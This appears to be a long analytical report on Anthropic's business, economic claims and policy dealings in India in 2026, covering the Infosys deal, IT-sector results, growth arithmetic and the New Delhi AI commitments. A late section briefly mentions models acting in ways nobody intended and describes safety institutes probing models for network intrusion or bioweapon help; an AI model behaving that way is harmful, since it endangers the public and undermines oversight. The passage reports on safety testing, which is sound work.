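On 17 February, the day after opening its Bengaluru office, Anthropic announced that Infosys would combine Claude and Claude Code with Topaz, its set of AI services. The two companies planned to build agents for telecommunications, financial services and manufacturing, and to use Claude in software development. Infosys says the work will begin in telecommunications, with a dedicated centre for building agents. Anthropic did not disclose a price or contract size.

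Amodei made his best case for the IT firms in Anthropic's announcement (2026), where he said that a model that performs well in a demonstration may be far from ready for a regulated industry, and that getting it there takes "domain expertise" of the kind Infosys has. For example, an agent that handles insurance claims has to follow the insurer's rules, leave a record for auditors and pass difficult cases to the right person. Someone who has worked with insurers for years knows those rules and their exceptions.

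The deal also shows how uncertain the gains are. It aims partly to make replacing old systems faster and cheaper for clients, but IT firms charge for that work. If Infosys uses Claude to do a migration with half the staff, it earns more only if it keeps part of the saving or wins more migrations.

Infosys has not tied itself to Anthropic. Its chief executive, Salil Parekh, said in October that it works with makers of both closed and open-weight models, and that Topaz helps clients switch between them and spend less on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. This is a sensible way to protect its business, because a client may well want advice on which model to buy from a company that doesn't make one.

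### Results, hiring and share prices since February

The results so far look more like stagnation than collapse. From July to September 2026, the five largest Indian IT services companies all earned more than a year earlier, but only Tech Mahindra grew quickly. The revenue figures below come from Gandharv's *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (2026) for Infosys and from EconoTimes' *India's Nifty IT Index Gains 16% From Sept. 30 Through Oct. 22* (2026) for the other companies. The staff numbers come from IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026) for HCLTech and from Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) for the rest.

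| Company | Quarterly revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Net change in staff over the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | $7.64 billion | 2.4% | +4,258 |
| Infosys | $5.15 billion | 1.5% | +4,480 |
| HCLTech | $3.72 billion | 2.6% | +6,450 |
| Wipro (IT services) | $2.61 billion | 0.6% | a large fall |
| Tech Mahindra | $1.69 billion | 7.2% | +1,928 |

Infosys also cut its revenue growth forecast for the year to March 2027 from 1.5–3 per cent to 1–2 per cent, as Dhruvaraj reported in *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%* (2026).

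The companies' AI business is growing much faster than the rest. AI work brought in 10.5 per cent of Infosys' revenue in the quarter, up from 8.2 per cent in the previous one. AI revenue rose by about $120 million, from roughly $420 million to $540 million. Total revenue rose by about $60 million, so revenue from everything else fell by around $60 million, or a little over 1 per cent in three months. Some of this may be relabelling, if Infosys now counts old work done with new tools as AI revenue. Even so, AI work seems to be largely replacing the older business and adding only a little to it.

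Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026) quotes Venu Lambu, chief executive of the IT company LTM, who said that firms were competing for large traditional deals at prices that were becoming "a bit unmanageable". It also quotes Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight, who said that AI had reduced prices and revenue for traditional work but was also helping firms protect their profit margins. TCS kept its operating margin at 24 per cent and Infosys at 21 per cent, according to *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). So clients are getting some of the savings from AI as lower prices, and the IT firms are keeping enough of them to stay about as profitable as before. This modestly supports Amodei's view that the firms have moats.

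Hiring is weaker than it looks. The five companies added 16,055 people between April and September, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, but the 2025 figure was low mainly because TCS had decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people. The companies also take on many new graduates at this time of year, and UnearthInsight estimated that graduates made up 60 to 65 per cent of the net increase. Vasu expected the full year's hiring to be the lowest in a decade relative to a workforce of more than a million.

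The pattern of job losses fits Amodei's comments less well. Neeti Sharma, who runs the recruitment firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that companies were laying off more people than they replaced, particularly those with five to 12 years' experience in maintaining applications, testing software by hand and providing technical support. She said AI was reducing the need for routine work in these roles. Hiring for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering was growing at about 16 per cent a year, but the people losing their jobs might not have the skills for it.

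Someone who has maintained a client's software for ten years should know a lot about how that client works. If this knowledge were becoming as valuable as Amodei suggests, firms would probably hold on to such people. Perhaps clients pay mostly for what senior managers and consultants know. In that case the moat may protect the company but do little for most of its staff.

Share prices have partly recovered. The Nifty IT index fell to 27,704.80 on 30 September, about 24 per cent below its level after the first February drop, and then rose nearly 16 per cent to 32,081.25 by 22 October. In mid-October it was still down about 16 per cent for the year.

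Better results were one reason for the rise, but EconoTimes also describes investors buying Indian IT shares as they pulled back from AI companies elsewhere. Indian newspapers call this the "reverse AI trade", and Business Today mentioned it again in late November in *TCS, Infosys, Mphasis shares climb as IT stocks see selective buying* (2026). On 4 December, with American technology shares set to fall, HCLTech rose 3.84 per cent to Rs 1,432 and Tech Mahindra 2.15 per cent to Rs 915.30, according to Business Today's *Nasdaq futures tumble! Will domestic IT stocks gain?* (2026). People who buy these shares as protection against an AI slump are not betting on the future Amodei describes, in which AI improves quickly and IT firms adapt.

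Ramkumar Ramamoorthy of the advisory firm Catalincs told Business Standard in October that AI adoption was still at an early stage, and that there was no material evidence of change in how these companies operate, make money or employ people. If adoption is that limited, the steady margins and weak growth are not yet much evidence of AI's effect on them.

### Anthropic's own services company

In May, Anthropic moved closer to the IT firms' business. It founded a company with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs to install Claude for medium-sized businesses, such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems. Anthropic's engineers work with the new company's staff to find where Claude would be useful, build a system around it and support the customer afterwards. In *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*, Lichtenberg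 (2026) says this puts Anthropic in direct competition with the world's largest consulting firms.

Anthropic disagrees, at least for now. *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) says that systems integrators lead this work for the largest companies and that Anthropic is still investing in those partnerships. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said demand for Claude was outpacing "any single delivery model". The biggest Indian IT firms also work largely for big companies, so they probably won't lose many existing clients to the new venture soon, but they could lose the chance to expand among smaller companies.

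The venture supports half of Amodei's argument, that knowledge of how institutions work is valuable. Anthropic would hardly help set up a company to sit down with clinicians and learn how they spend their day if it weren't. But this knowledge is a moat only if competitors find it hard to acquire. Amodei told Kamath that Indian companies would be better than Anthropic at consulting and integration, "particularly for the Indian market". Less than three months later, Anthropic was helping to build a business that does both. With enough money and engineers, Anthropic can apparently acquire this knowledge, at least for medium-sized customers. It has not announced a similar company for India, where local firms have more of an advantage.

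### Start-ups and the risk of being a wrapper

Amodei sees the main opening for Indian entrepreneurs in the application layer, the products that companies build on someone else's model. Anthropic releases new models often, and each one makes some of these products workable for the first time. For instance, a start-up might have given up on a tool that checks building plans because the model misread every fifth drawing. If the next model misreads one in a thousand, the tool may work. Amodei said this constant change is also why the API business hasn't become a commodity business, in which identical products compete only on price.

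A new model gives a start-up a real opportunity, but its rivals get the model on the same day, and Anthropic has it first. A better model can also make an existing product unnecessary if that product's main purpose was to correct the old model's mistakes.

Kamath imagined building an application in JP Nagar, a neighbourhood of Bengaluru, and finding customers for it. He feared that Anthropic would eventually want the revenue for itself and improve the product in ways he never could. Friends at Harvey, a legal AI company that built on OpenAI's models, had a similar worry about OpenAI.

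Amodei said a start-up shouldn't be "just a wrapper", meaning a few instructions to Claude behind a new interface. Anyone can copy that, he said, so the danger isn't specific to Anthropic. He also said many fields need knowledge Anthropic doesn't have. Most of its employees aren't biologists, so moving into biological discovery would be inefficient, and financial services involve so much regulation that "it just doesn't make sense for us to do that". But he would not promise that Anthropic would never build competing products, citing Claude Code as one it had built. Anthropic's staff write code all day, so they know what programmers need, and he said the company had become a very strong competitor in coding tools.

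Amodei's answer was honest, but the line he drew around financial services has not held up well. Earlier in the conversation, Kamath said he was using Claude to research stock markets, and Amodei told him that Anthropic had "an optimized Claude for financial services". Anthropic has since released ten plugins for financial services and insurance companies, and connections to Microsoft's office software. It had also launched tools for legal work, Harvey's field, about two weeks before the interview.

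Amodei could rightly reply that a plugin that helps an analyst is very different from a regulated lender or broker, and Anthropic has shown no sign of wanting to become a bank. But many start-ups sell tools to banks and don't hold licences themselves, so his reassurance is worth much less to them.

The Indian companies that Anthropic named in February vary widely in how well they meet his test. Razorpay, a payments company, uses AI in its risk systems and across its operations. Releasing a better model wouldn't give Anthropic Razorpay's merchants or its record of their payments. CRED likewise uses Claude Code to improve an app that already has its own customers. Both companies use Claude as a tool and would look for another if it disappeared.

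Enterpret analyses what customers tell businesses about their products. Claude powers its assistant, and the company has built a connection that brings its findings directly into Claude. Clients with years of customer feedback stored with Enterpret have a reason to stay, but the connection also gets them used to asking their questions in Anthropic's product.

Emergent and Rocket are in the most danger. Emergent lets people create software by describing what they want, and Rocket helps office staff without technical training build apps and websites. In less than five months, Emergent attracted two million users and reached $25 million in annual recurring revenue, using only Claude to build its product. This growth strongly supports Amodei's point about new openings, since a product like this would barely have worked with the models of a few years earlier. But that revenue is only about $12.50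 a year per user, and five months is too short to tell whether customers will stay.

Both companies also work in the field where Amodei says Anthropic has special insight. He told Kamath that Anthropic released Cowork partly because people without technical training were keen on Claude Code but found its text-only command line hard to use. Emergent and Rocket are looking for customers who want software but can't program. The two start-ups may still do well, perhaps by being easier to use or by offering several companies' models. But Kamath's fear is reasonable in their case, and Amodei's answer gives them little protection.

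### Advice to young Indians

Amodei advised Kamath's younger listeners to look for work that involves relating to people, work that combines analysis with the physical world, such as semiconductors, or a business that builds on AI. He also told them to develop critical thinking, so that they don't fall for fake images and scams. He expects AI to take over coding first and software engineering as a whole later, although design, judging what users want and managing teams of AI models may still need people.

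## The claim that AI could make India grow by 20 to 25 per cent a year

During Amodei's conversation with Nandan Nilekani on 19 February, the moderator, Rahul Matthan, asked him how he would rewrite *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on what could go right with AI, for India. Amodei began with medical research and then turned to growth. In Digital Watch's transcript, he says he has wondered whether AI could bring rich countries growth of 10 per cent, "which sounds absurd". India still has a lot of catching up to do, so he wondered about its economy, "could there be 20 or 25 percent growth". He said this also sounded absurd and was "unknown anywhere in the world".

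Matthan asked Nilekani what governments should do to unlock the growth that "Dario dreams of". Nilekani doubted the 25 per cent figure and said, "If I get 10, I'll be happy."

Some press coverage presented the remark as firmer than it was. Business Today (2026) called it "a very ambitious prediction". Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026) quotes the Indian figure accurately, but reports that Amodei said AI could lead to 10 per cent growth in the developed world, without mentioning that he was only wondering. Amodei gave no date or probability for either figure.

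Business Today also asked in a heading whether India could "Hit 25% Economic Growth", which a reader could take for a one-off gain. Amodei didn't say "a year" in that sentence, but he was talking about growth rates, and the essay he was discussing uses annual ones. A one-off gain of 25 per cent would be much smaller, equal to about three years of growth at India's present rate.

The same article reports that Amodei called India the ultimate "test lab", but that phrase isn't in the transcript of this conversation either. The closest he came was saying that a population as large as India's allows many experiments in health research.

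### The arithmetic

An economy that grows at a steady annual rate g doubles in this many years:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and g is 0.25 for growth of 25 per cent. After ten years the economy is (1 + g)^10 times its original size.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 10.2 | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 times |
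| 25% | 3.1 | 9.3 times |

India's output per person is a little under $3,000 a year, and nearly half of its workers are in farming. Ten years of growth at 25 per cent would raise output per person to roughly $25,000, about the level of Poland in the mid-2020s.

India's economy is already growing fast. After adjusting for inflation, it grew 7.9 per cent year on year in both July to September 2026 and the half-year from April, according to Xinhua's *India's GDP grows 7.9 pct in Q2 FY2026-27* (2026). In August, the Indian rating agency ICRA forecast growth of 7.1 per cent for the year to March 2027 in *Economic Outlook & Macro Trends* (2026). Amodei's range is about three times these rates.

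The fastest sustained growth rates on record are closer to Nilekani's number. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei cites the East Asian economies that grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century. China averaged about the same for three decades after 1978.

Amodei's remark that such growth is "unknown anywhere in the world" is right for large countries, which are the useful comparison for India, but not for small oil states. Guyana began pumping oil offshore in December 2019, and its economy grew by more than 40 per cent in 2020, by around 60 per cent in 2022 and by more than 40 per cent again in 2024. Because Guyana has only about 800,000 people, one new industry could produce far more than the whole economy had before. No discovery of that kind could do the same for a country of 1.4 billion.

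### Catch-up, talent and eagerness

Amodei gave three reasons for singling out India: its room for catch-up growth, its technical ability and its eagerness to adopt AI. Catch-up growth is the fast growth a poorer economy can achieve by adopting methods already used in richer ones. A factory in Tamil Nadu, for example, can buy machines that engineers in Japan spent 40 years improving. Amodei said India had the "base ingredients" and that AI could "help to tie them together". This is plausible, since poorer countries often lack the know-how to use a method more than they lack the method. An AI model that can explain how to run a cold-storage warehouse, in Marathi and at any hour, could supply some of that know-how.

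Amodei had been more careful in the essay, where he called growth of 20 per cent a year across the developing world "a dream scenario" that would not happen by default. The range he floated in New Delhi goes up to 25 per cent. In the dream scenario, half the growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of technologies that AI had accelerated. He was also less confident in the essay about AI's effect on growth than about its ability to invent things, because economies involve "a lot of constraints from humans", including corruption and weak institutions.

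India's technical talent can't produce such growth alone. The group of services that includes finance, property, IT and professional work grew by 11.8 per cent in July to September. If that group makes up a quarter of the economy and everything else keeps growing at 7 per cent, the group would have to grow by 79 per cent in the first year for the whole economy to grow by 25 per cent.

Farming is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic notes that farming makes up nearly a sixth of India's economy and employs nearly half of its workers. Farming and mining together grew by only 1.2 per cent in the latest quarter. If farming kept growing at about that rate, the rest of the economy would have to grow by almost 30 per cent a year for the whole economy to grow by 25 per cent.

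India invests roughly a third of its output each year in things like roads, machines and power stations, and grows by 7 or 8 per cent. At that ratio, growing by 25 per cent would require investing more than its entire annual output. India could borrow some of the money abroad, but it would mostly need each rupee invested to yield more than three times as much extra output as it does now.

AI might help with this, since software needs few buildings and better planning gets more out of existing factories. But someone still has to build power stations, so growth of 20 or 25 per cent seems to need both the AI that Amodei expects within a few years and capable robots, or something equally useful for physical work.

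### What economists expect

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth in developing countries are far lower. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects AI and related technologies to add between 0.2 and 1 percentage point a year to Asia's growth, according to Times of Oman's *AI could add up to 1 percentage point to Asia's growth annually* (2026). The top of that range would raise India's growth from 7.9 to 8.9 per cent. The IMF has also estimated that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by nearly 4 per cent over ten years, or about 0.4 per cent a year, if governments fix gaps in power, internet access and data infrastructure, as Paul (2026) reports in *AI can lift sub-Saharan Africa's GDP by 4% if key barriers addressed*.

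The World Bank's World Development Report 2026 says AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade "what might otherwise take a century" if their governments quickly improve electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. But according to Prokerala's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026), AI could meaningfully raise productivity in only 16.2 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 18.7 per cent in rich ones. If AI doubled the output of workers in those jobs in developing countries, and they were about as productive as average to begin with, total output would rise by 16 per cent. That would be a one-time gain, smaller than a single year of the growth Amodei imagined.

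These estimates probably assume AI tools similar to today's, while Amodei is talking about AI that surpasses most people at most cognitive tasks. Official forecasters have little experience of modelling such AI, so their low numbers don't refute his claim. Anthropic's own economists have published a model built for his scenario, which is a better test.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, released in September 2026, models the American economy up to 2030. In its "substantial" scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work, though businesses use it for much less, and the economy grows at twice its normal rate. In the "extreme" scenario, AI outperforms people at the vast majority of knowledge work, businesses adopt it quickly, and growth reaches 15 per cent a year. That scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves. Some economists who reviewed the work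 thought it was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

Anthropic's most extreme scenario for the United States is well above the 10 per cent Amodei wondered about for rich countries, which makes 20 per cent in India look a little less absurd if catch-up growth comes on top. However, the model's gains come from knowledge work, which employs about 62 per cent of American workers, and India has far less of it to automate. Amodei mentioned that India has more room for catch-up growth than the United States, but not this limit.

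Economic theory allows for still faster growth. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, published a report in 2021 on whether the world economy might grow by more than 30 per cent a year before 2100. For most of history, higher output supported more people, who produced more output and ideas, so growth sped up. From the late nineteenth century, richer families had fewer children, which broke this feedback loop. AI that can replace workers could restart it, because a richer economy could build more AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers such work useful as a thought experiment but limited in its methods, and notes that growth of 30 per cent is unprecedented even among developing countries that are catching up fast.

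Even if the theory is right, the growth may not happen in India, because the loop would start wherever the chips and data centres are. According to *Read With Me*, Chiang's notes on an interview Amodei gave at Davos, Amodei himself fears that about 10 million people, mainly in Silicon Valley, could form a separate economy growing at 50 per cent while other places are cut off from it.

### Fast models and slow adoption

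The main objection to growth of 20 or 25 per cent is that AI will spread too slowly. Suppose AI would eventually triple India's output. That would add about 25 per cent a year to growth if it took five years, 12 per cent if it took ten, and less than 6 per cent if it took twenty. Someone can therefore share Amodei's view of what AI will be able to do and still expect a growth rate near Nilekani's.

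Amodei largely accepts the objection, and described it to Matthan as a "duality" between fast-improving models and slow adoption. Earlier that month he had explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why adoption is slow. Before a large company can use Claude Code, its lawyers have to approve it and it has to pass security checks. The company's leaders then have to justify the cost and work out how to introduce the tool to perhaps 3,000 programmers. Start-ups adopt the same tool many months sooner. Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than earlier technologies, "but not infinitely fast".

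Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do the job. He argued that companies hire people all the time, and that an AI should be easier to take on than a new employee because it can read a company's files in minutes. If he is right, adoption is slow today mostly because the models aren't good enough, and better ones will spread quickly. That would support Amodei's case for fast growth, but Amodei disagreed with Patel and said that diffusion was "very real".

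He also told Patel that he worried more about the developing world than about rich countries, because developing countries lack "functioning markets" and their people could get left behind. He named India as one of the places where Anthropic works with people who deliver medicine and health care. A few days later in New Delhi, he wondered whether India could grow faster than any large country ever has. India can be unusually promising even if AI doesn't reach many of its people, but growth of 25 per cent would be hard to achieve without them.

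Nilekani has more experience of this problem than almost anyone. He said that diffusion "is both an art and a science" and involves institutions, policy, trust and negotiations with established businesses as well as newcomers. He drew on Aadhaar, which covers 1.4 billion people, and on UPI, a system for instant payments between bank accounts, which handles about 20 billion transactions a month. (Outlook India's *AI's Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026) gives 200 billion, apparently by mistake.)

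Aadhaar and UPI provide evidence for both men's views. They show that India can bring digital technology to more than a billion people, which few other countries could attempt. But Aadhaar took more than five years to reach its first billion people, and UPI took nearly a decade to reach its present size, even though both had strong government backing and each did one fairly simple thing. India's economy has not grown by 10 per cent in any full year since UPI started in 2016. Cheap payments and reliable identity checks have been very useful to Indians, but they have not caused anything like the growth Amodei described.

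Language is another barrier. Amodei said that many farmers speak one of India's less common regional languages, and that models perform worst in these. Anthropic's work on ten Indian languages had improved Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model it released that week, but he said that "we're not all the way there yet". The ten are among the most widely spoken, so the farmers he described may still have to wait for a model that works well in their language. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *In India, Language Is AI's Next Infrastructure Challenge* mentions Assamese, which is not one of the ten, as a language in which a model might falter.

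### Whether the Global South follows India

In his keynote that morning, Amodei gave another reason for India's importance. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he said that India's technology and ways of working "have historically set a standard for the global south". He said they had also helped to spread technology and "humanitarian benefits", a phrase taken from the clearer wording in Outlook Business' *India Has Central Role to Play Amid Challenges Around AI's Potential Misuse* (2026). He hoped that AI's benefits would start in India and spread outwards in the same way.

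There are good historical examples, though Amodei didn't give one. In 2001 the Indian drug company Cipla offered HIV treatment for about $350 a year, when Western companies were charging more than $10,000. Indian generics later became the basis of treatment across Africa. India's digital systems have also spread abroad. Nilekani said that about 40 countries now run some version of digital public infrastructure, and that delegates from 109 countries attended a recent meeting on it in Cape Town.

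"Some version" is a loose test, though, and India is not the only model. Kenya's hugely successful mobile payment service, M-Pesa, began nine years before UPI. Brazil's central bank built its own instant payment system, Pix. "Often set an example" would be more accurate than "set a standard".

Nilekani offered the best evidence that AI projects could spread in this way. His team took nine months to make an AI service for farmers work safely in Maharashtra. Ethiopia then did the same in three months using what the team had learned, and a version for animal husbandry with Amul, the Indian dairy cooperative, took three weeks. He wants to package such lessons as "diffusion pathways", playbooks that cover software, data, safeguards and how to bring institutions on board. The day before the talk, he and his partners launched a plan for 100 of these pathways by 2030. Voice&Data (2026) lists Anthropic,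 Google, the Gates Foundation and the United Nations Development Programme as members of the coalition behind the plan.

The time taken to launch a service fell from nine months to three weeks, which is impressive, but Nilekani didn't say how many farmers in Ethiopia use the service or whether they earn more. A playbook can shorten the technical work and the negotiations, but it may do much less for a farmer who has no signal or doesn't trust the advice.

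The World Bank has since taken a view similar to Amodei's. In October its chief economist, Michael Kremer, said that India's progress in AI was addressing broader development problems as well as its own, according to IANS's *India's progress in AI holds lessons for wider developing economies* (2026). His predecessor, Indermit Gill, had argued in August that poorer countries don't need large models or big data centres and should adapt "small, low-cost AI tools" to local conditions. Gill's argument fits India's role as an example quite well, but it makes Anthropic's role less certain, since Claude is neither small nor especially cheap.

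### The non-profit projects

Amodei supported his hopes with a list of Indian non-profits that Anthropic works with. Anthropic's February announcement gives the details.

| Partner | Project | Scale in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pratham | Exam practice with Claude | 1,500 students in 20 schools, plus a version for over 5,000 women who had left school |
| Central Square Foundation | Advice and free API use for groups that build AI tools for primary schools | No number given |
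| EkStep Foundation | Expert advice for farmers, through the OpenAgriNet project | In preparation |
| Adalat AI | Court case updates, translations and summaries over WhatsApp | A new national helpline |
| Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project | Tests of how well models handle tasks such as farming and law in Indian languages | In development |

These are sensible choices. India has 50 million pending court cases, and people often wait months for a routine update or travel to court to ask for one. A helpline that answers in their own language could save them a day's wages. The tests with Karya may be the most useful project for other countries, because Anthropic intends to publish them. Anyone could check whether a model gives good farming advice in Telugu before a government relies on it.

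The projects were also very small. Pratham's two programmes reached about 6,500 learners in a country with roughly 250 million schoolchildren, and Pratham planned to expand from 20 schools to 100 by the end of 2026. The announcement gives no test scores, farm yields or waiting times, so it shows what Anthropic and its partners were trying to do but not yet whether it works.

Even if these projects succeeded greatly, they would add little to India's growth rate. If the farming project raised the output of every farm in India by 10 per cent, the economy would get a one-time boost of about 1.7 per cent. An economy growing at 25 per cent a year grows that much in four weeks. But a 10 per cent rise in farm output would be a very large gain for hundreds of millions of poor people. The projects are a good argument that AI can help India, whether or not growth ever exceeds 8 per cent.

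### Fast growth and lost jobs

Amodei also warned that growth on this scale could put people out of work. He told Matthan that his concerns about displacement were "of particular relevance to India", and said in the keynote that AI would "greatly grow the economic pie" but might bring "a time of disruption" because it was happening so fast. According to i-SCOOP's summary, he predicted in his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, while growth eventually reached 10 to 20 per cent.

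One of Amodei's remedies is for AI companies to steer their customers away from "cost savings", or doing the same work with fewer people, and towards "innovation", or doing more with the same number. Fortune (2026) quotes this distinction from his essay. He concedes that the market will eventually produce both, so steering can probably give workers more time but not much else.

The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in developing countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income countries. India is probably more exposed than the average developing country because of its large IT services industry, and the jobs at risk there are among those that Indian graduates most want. Nilekani warned in the same conversation that resentment among blue-collar workers had led to "the train wreck of globalization", and that white-collar resentment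 could do the same to AI.

Growth may not compensate the people who lose out. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the American economy in 2030 is 32 per cent larger than it would have been without AI, but workers' share of income falls from about 60 per cent to 45 per cent. Workers as a group therefore earn almost the same as they would have without AI, while knowledge workers earn more than 10 per cent less.

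## India as a partner in AI policy and safety testing

In his keynote, Amodei asked India to help manage both the job losses he expected and the dangers of the models themselves. He worried that AI models might act in ways nobody intended, which he called "autonomous behavior", and that individuals and governments might misuse them. In Digital Watch's transcript, he spends only one sentence on why India in particular should help, saying that as the world's largest democracy it could be "a partner and leader" on AI's security and economic risks.

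He didn't explain why being a large democracy would make a country a leader on AI risk, but a likely argument is that both size and democracy matter. India's size gives it a stake, since nearly a fifth of the world's people live there. Democracy matters if one of the risks is that governments will use AI against their own people. Amodei has said that AI may be uniquely suited to autocracy and surveillance, according to the profile published with *We Have Spent 3 Decades Building Business In India* (2026), a second transcript of the speech. Someone with that fear would want democracies to set the standards.

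Neither quality helps India find a dangerous flaw in a model. Britain, with about a twentieth of India's population, has one of the world's most capable testing institutes because it hired specialists and persuaded companies to give them access to models. Amodei gave a fair reason to want India's help, but India's ability to provide it depends on its institutions, money and access to the models.

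### The three proposals

Amodei wanted to work with India on testing models for safety and security risks. Several countries' AI security institutes already do this kind of testing. Government specialists get access to a model, sometimes before the public does, and try to make it do harm. They might ask it to break into a simulated company network, or check whether it will help someone make a biological weapon. The developer can then fix any problems they find or delay the release.

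He also offered to share what Anthropic knows about AI and jobs. The company's Economic Index sorts Claude conversations by type of work and publishes the totals. Amodei hoped to exchange information with the Indian government and hold meetings with economists, labour leaders and policymakers. He said Anthropic would join the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a set of company pledges India was launching that morning, and presented the economic research as part of them.

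Amodei introduced the economic work with the words "even more" and called it "a particularly strong opportunity", so he seems to have put it ahead of safety testing. He didn't name an Indian agency, a date or a budget for either.

The jobs data would be useful to India, but limited. If the labour ministry wanted to know whether call centres in Pune were hiring fewer people, Anthropic could report that more Indians were using Claude to answer customer complaints. It couldn't say whether this had replaced anyone, because it sees conversations with Claude but has no access to the call centres' payroll records. Its Indian users are also unusually technical, and OpenAI's much larger user base there would give a broader sample.

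### The New Delhi commitments

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the commitments shortly after Amodei's speech. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) gives the title of each commitment and describes what the companies promised.

| Commitment | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage" | To produce anonymised, aggregated evidence on how people use AI, so that governments can make policy on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change |
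| "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations" | To work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for testing AI in underrepresented languages and cultures |

The second commitment leaves each company free to choose its own tools and methods of evaluation.

According to the transcript of the launch, Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw said there were two commitments but then listed four, the third and fourth of which were versions of the second. He called a dozen company leaders to the stage by their first names, including "Sam" and "Dario", and invited Modi to join them. This was probably the line-up in which Altman and Amodei avoided holding hands.

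Thirteen developers signed, according to Singh. Telecomlive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers: Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. Singh also names Amazon.

Vaishnaw called the commitments voluntary, and he mentioned no deadline, penalty or body that would check on the companies. The commitments also cover things the companies have commercial reasons to do. Anthropic was already publishing its Economic Index and had been working on ten Indian languages for about six months. A public promise to continue may still help, because it makes quietly stopping more embarrassing.

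Sixteen companies had made stricter pledges at the Seoul summit in 2024, when they agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Meta among them. The companies promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. Those promises were also voluntary, but outsiders could notice if a company broke them. It is much harder to say what would count as breaking the New Delhi commitments.

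The New Delhi commitments cover jobs data and tests in Indian languages, both of which Amodei mentioned in his keynote, but not the testing for dangerous capabilities that he also proposed.

Progress reports seem to come mainly from the companies. NDTV's *Anthropic Announces Expansion In India* reports that in August, six months after signing, Anthropic described "steady progress". Anthropic cited a company-wide effort to improve Claude in India's most widely spoken languages and its own move to local servers. The move allows projects with state governments and public health programmes, but neither commitment requires it.

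### India's AI Safety Institute

India's official body for this work is the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which Vaishnaw announced in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. Carnegie Endowment (2024) had already called AI safety "a policy imperative for India" and argued that a national institute could supply the necessary expertise, probably with the private sector's backing.

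The institute uses a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central office coordinates work done elsewhere. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, describes it as connecting universities, start-ups, companies and government bodies, which are developing tools and frameworks. Early projects have covered subjects such as biased models and deepfake detection. These projects are worthwhile and suit a country whose citizens mostly encounter AI as users. But the institute is a network of research projects rather than a laboratory with its own testers. It has no legal power to demand a model from a developer, and it isn't publicly known to have tested a frontier model before release.

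*India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion piece published in Hindustan Times on 1 October 2026, shows how little impression the existing institute has made. India had officially had one for 20 months by then. The piece warns that if India waits, other countries will define AI safety for the developing world and India "will inherit their answers".

Limited funding is part of the problem. Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian policy research centre, found that the government had cut the IndiaAI Mission's budget for the year to March 2026 from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore (a crore is 10 million). The next year's budget is Rs 1,000 crore, or roughly $110 million. The mission spent only about Rs 19 crore in its first year. Even if it spends the full Rs 1,000 crore, after three years it will have used less than 18 per cent of its five-year allocation of Rs 10,300 crore.

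That money also has to pay for computing power, datasets, training and Indian AI models, since safety is only one of the mission's seven parts. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI safety institute, more than India has budgeted this year for the entire mission.

India is still interested in AI. The Takshashila Institution counted 11 mentions of AI in the latest budget speech, all about uses in areas like farming, education and public services. NatStrat's *India's AI Gambit* (2026), a think-tank report published a month before the summit, likewise described Indian strategy as centred on social inclusion, while the major powers pursued scientific discovery and strategic dominance. The testing Amodei was offering to help with was therefore not a high priority for India, and the country's limited capacity for it reflects that choice as well as a lack of money.

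### Sector rules and no general AI law

India also prefers to govern AI through laws it already has. In guidelines published in November 2025, the IT ministry concluded that the country didn't need a separate AI act for now, because existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime cover many of the harms. One of the seven principles in the guidelines is "Innovation over Restraint". The ministry proposed a governance group to coordinate policy across government, a national database of AI incidents and a mostly advisory role for the safety institute.

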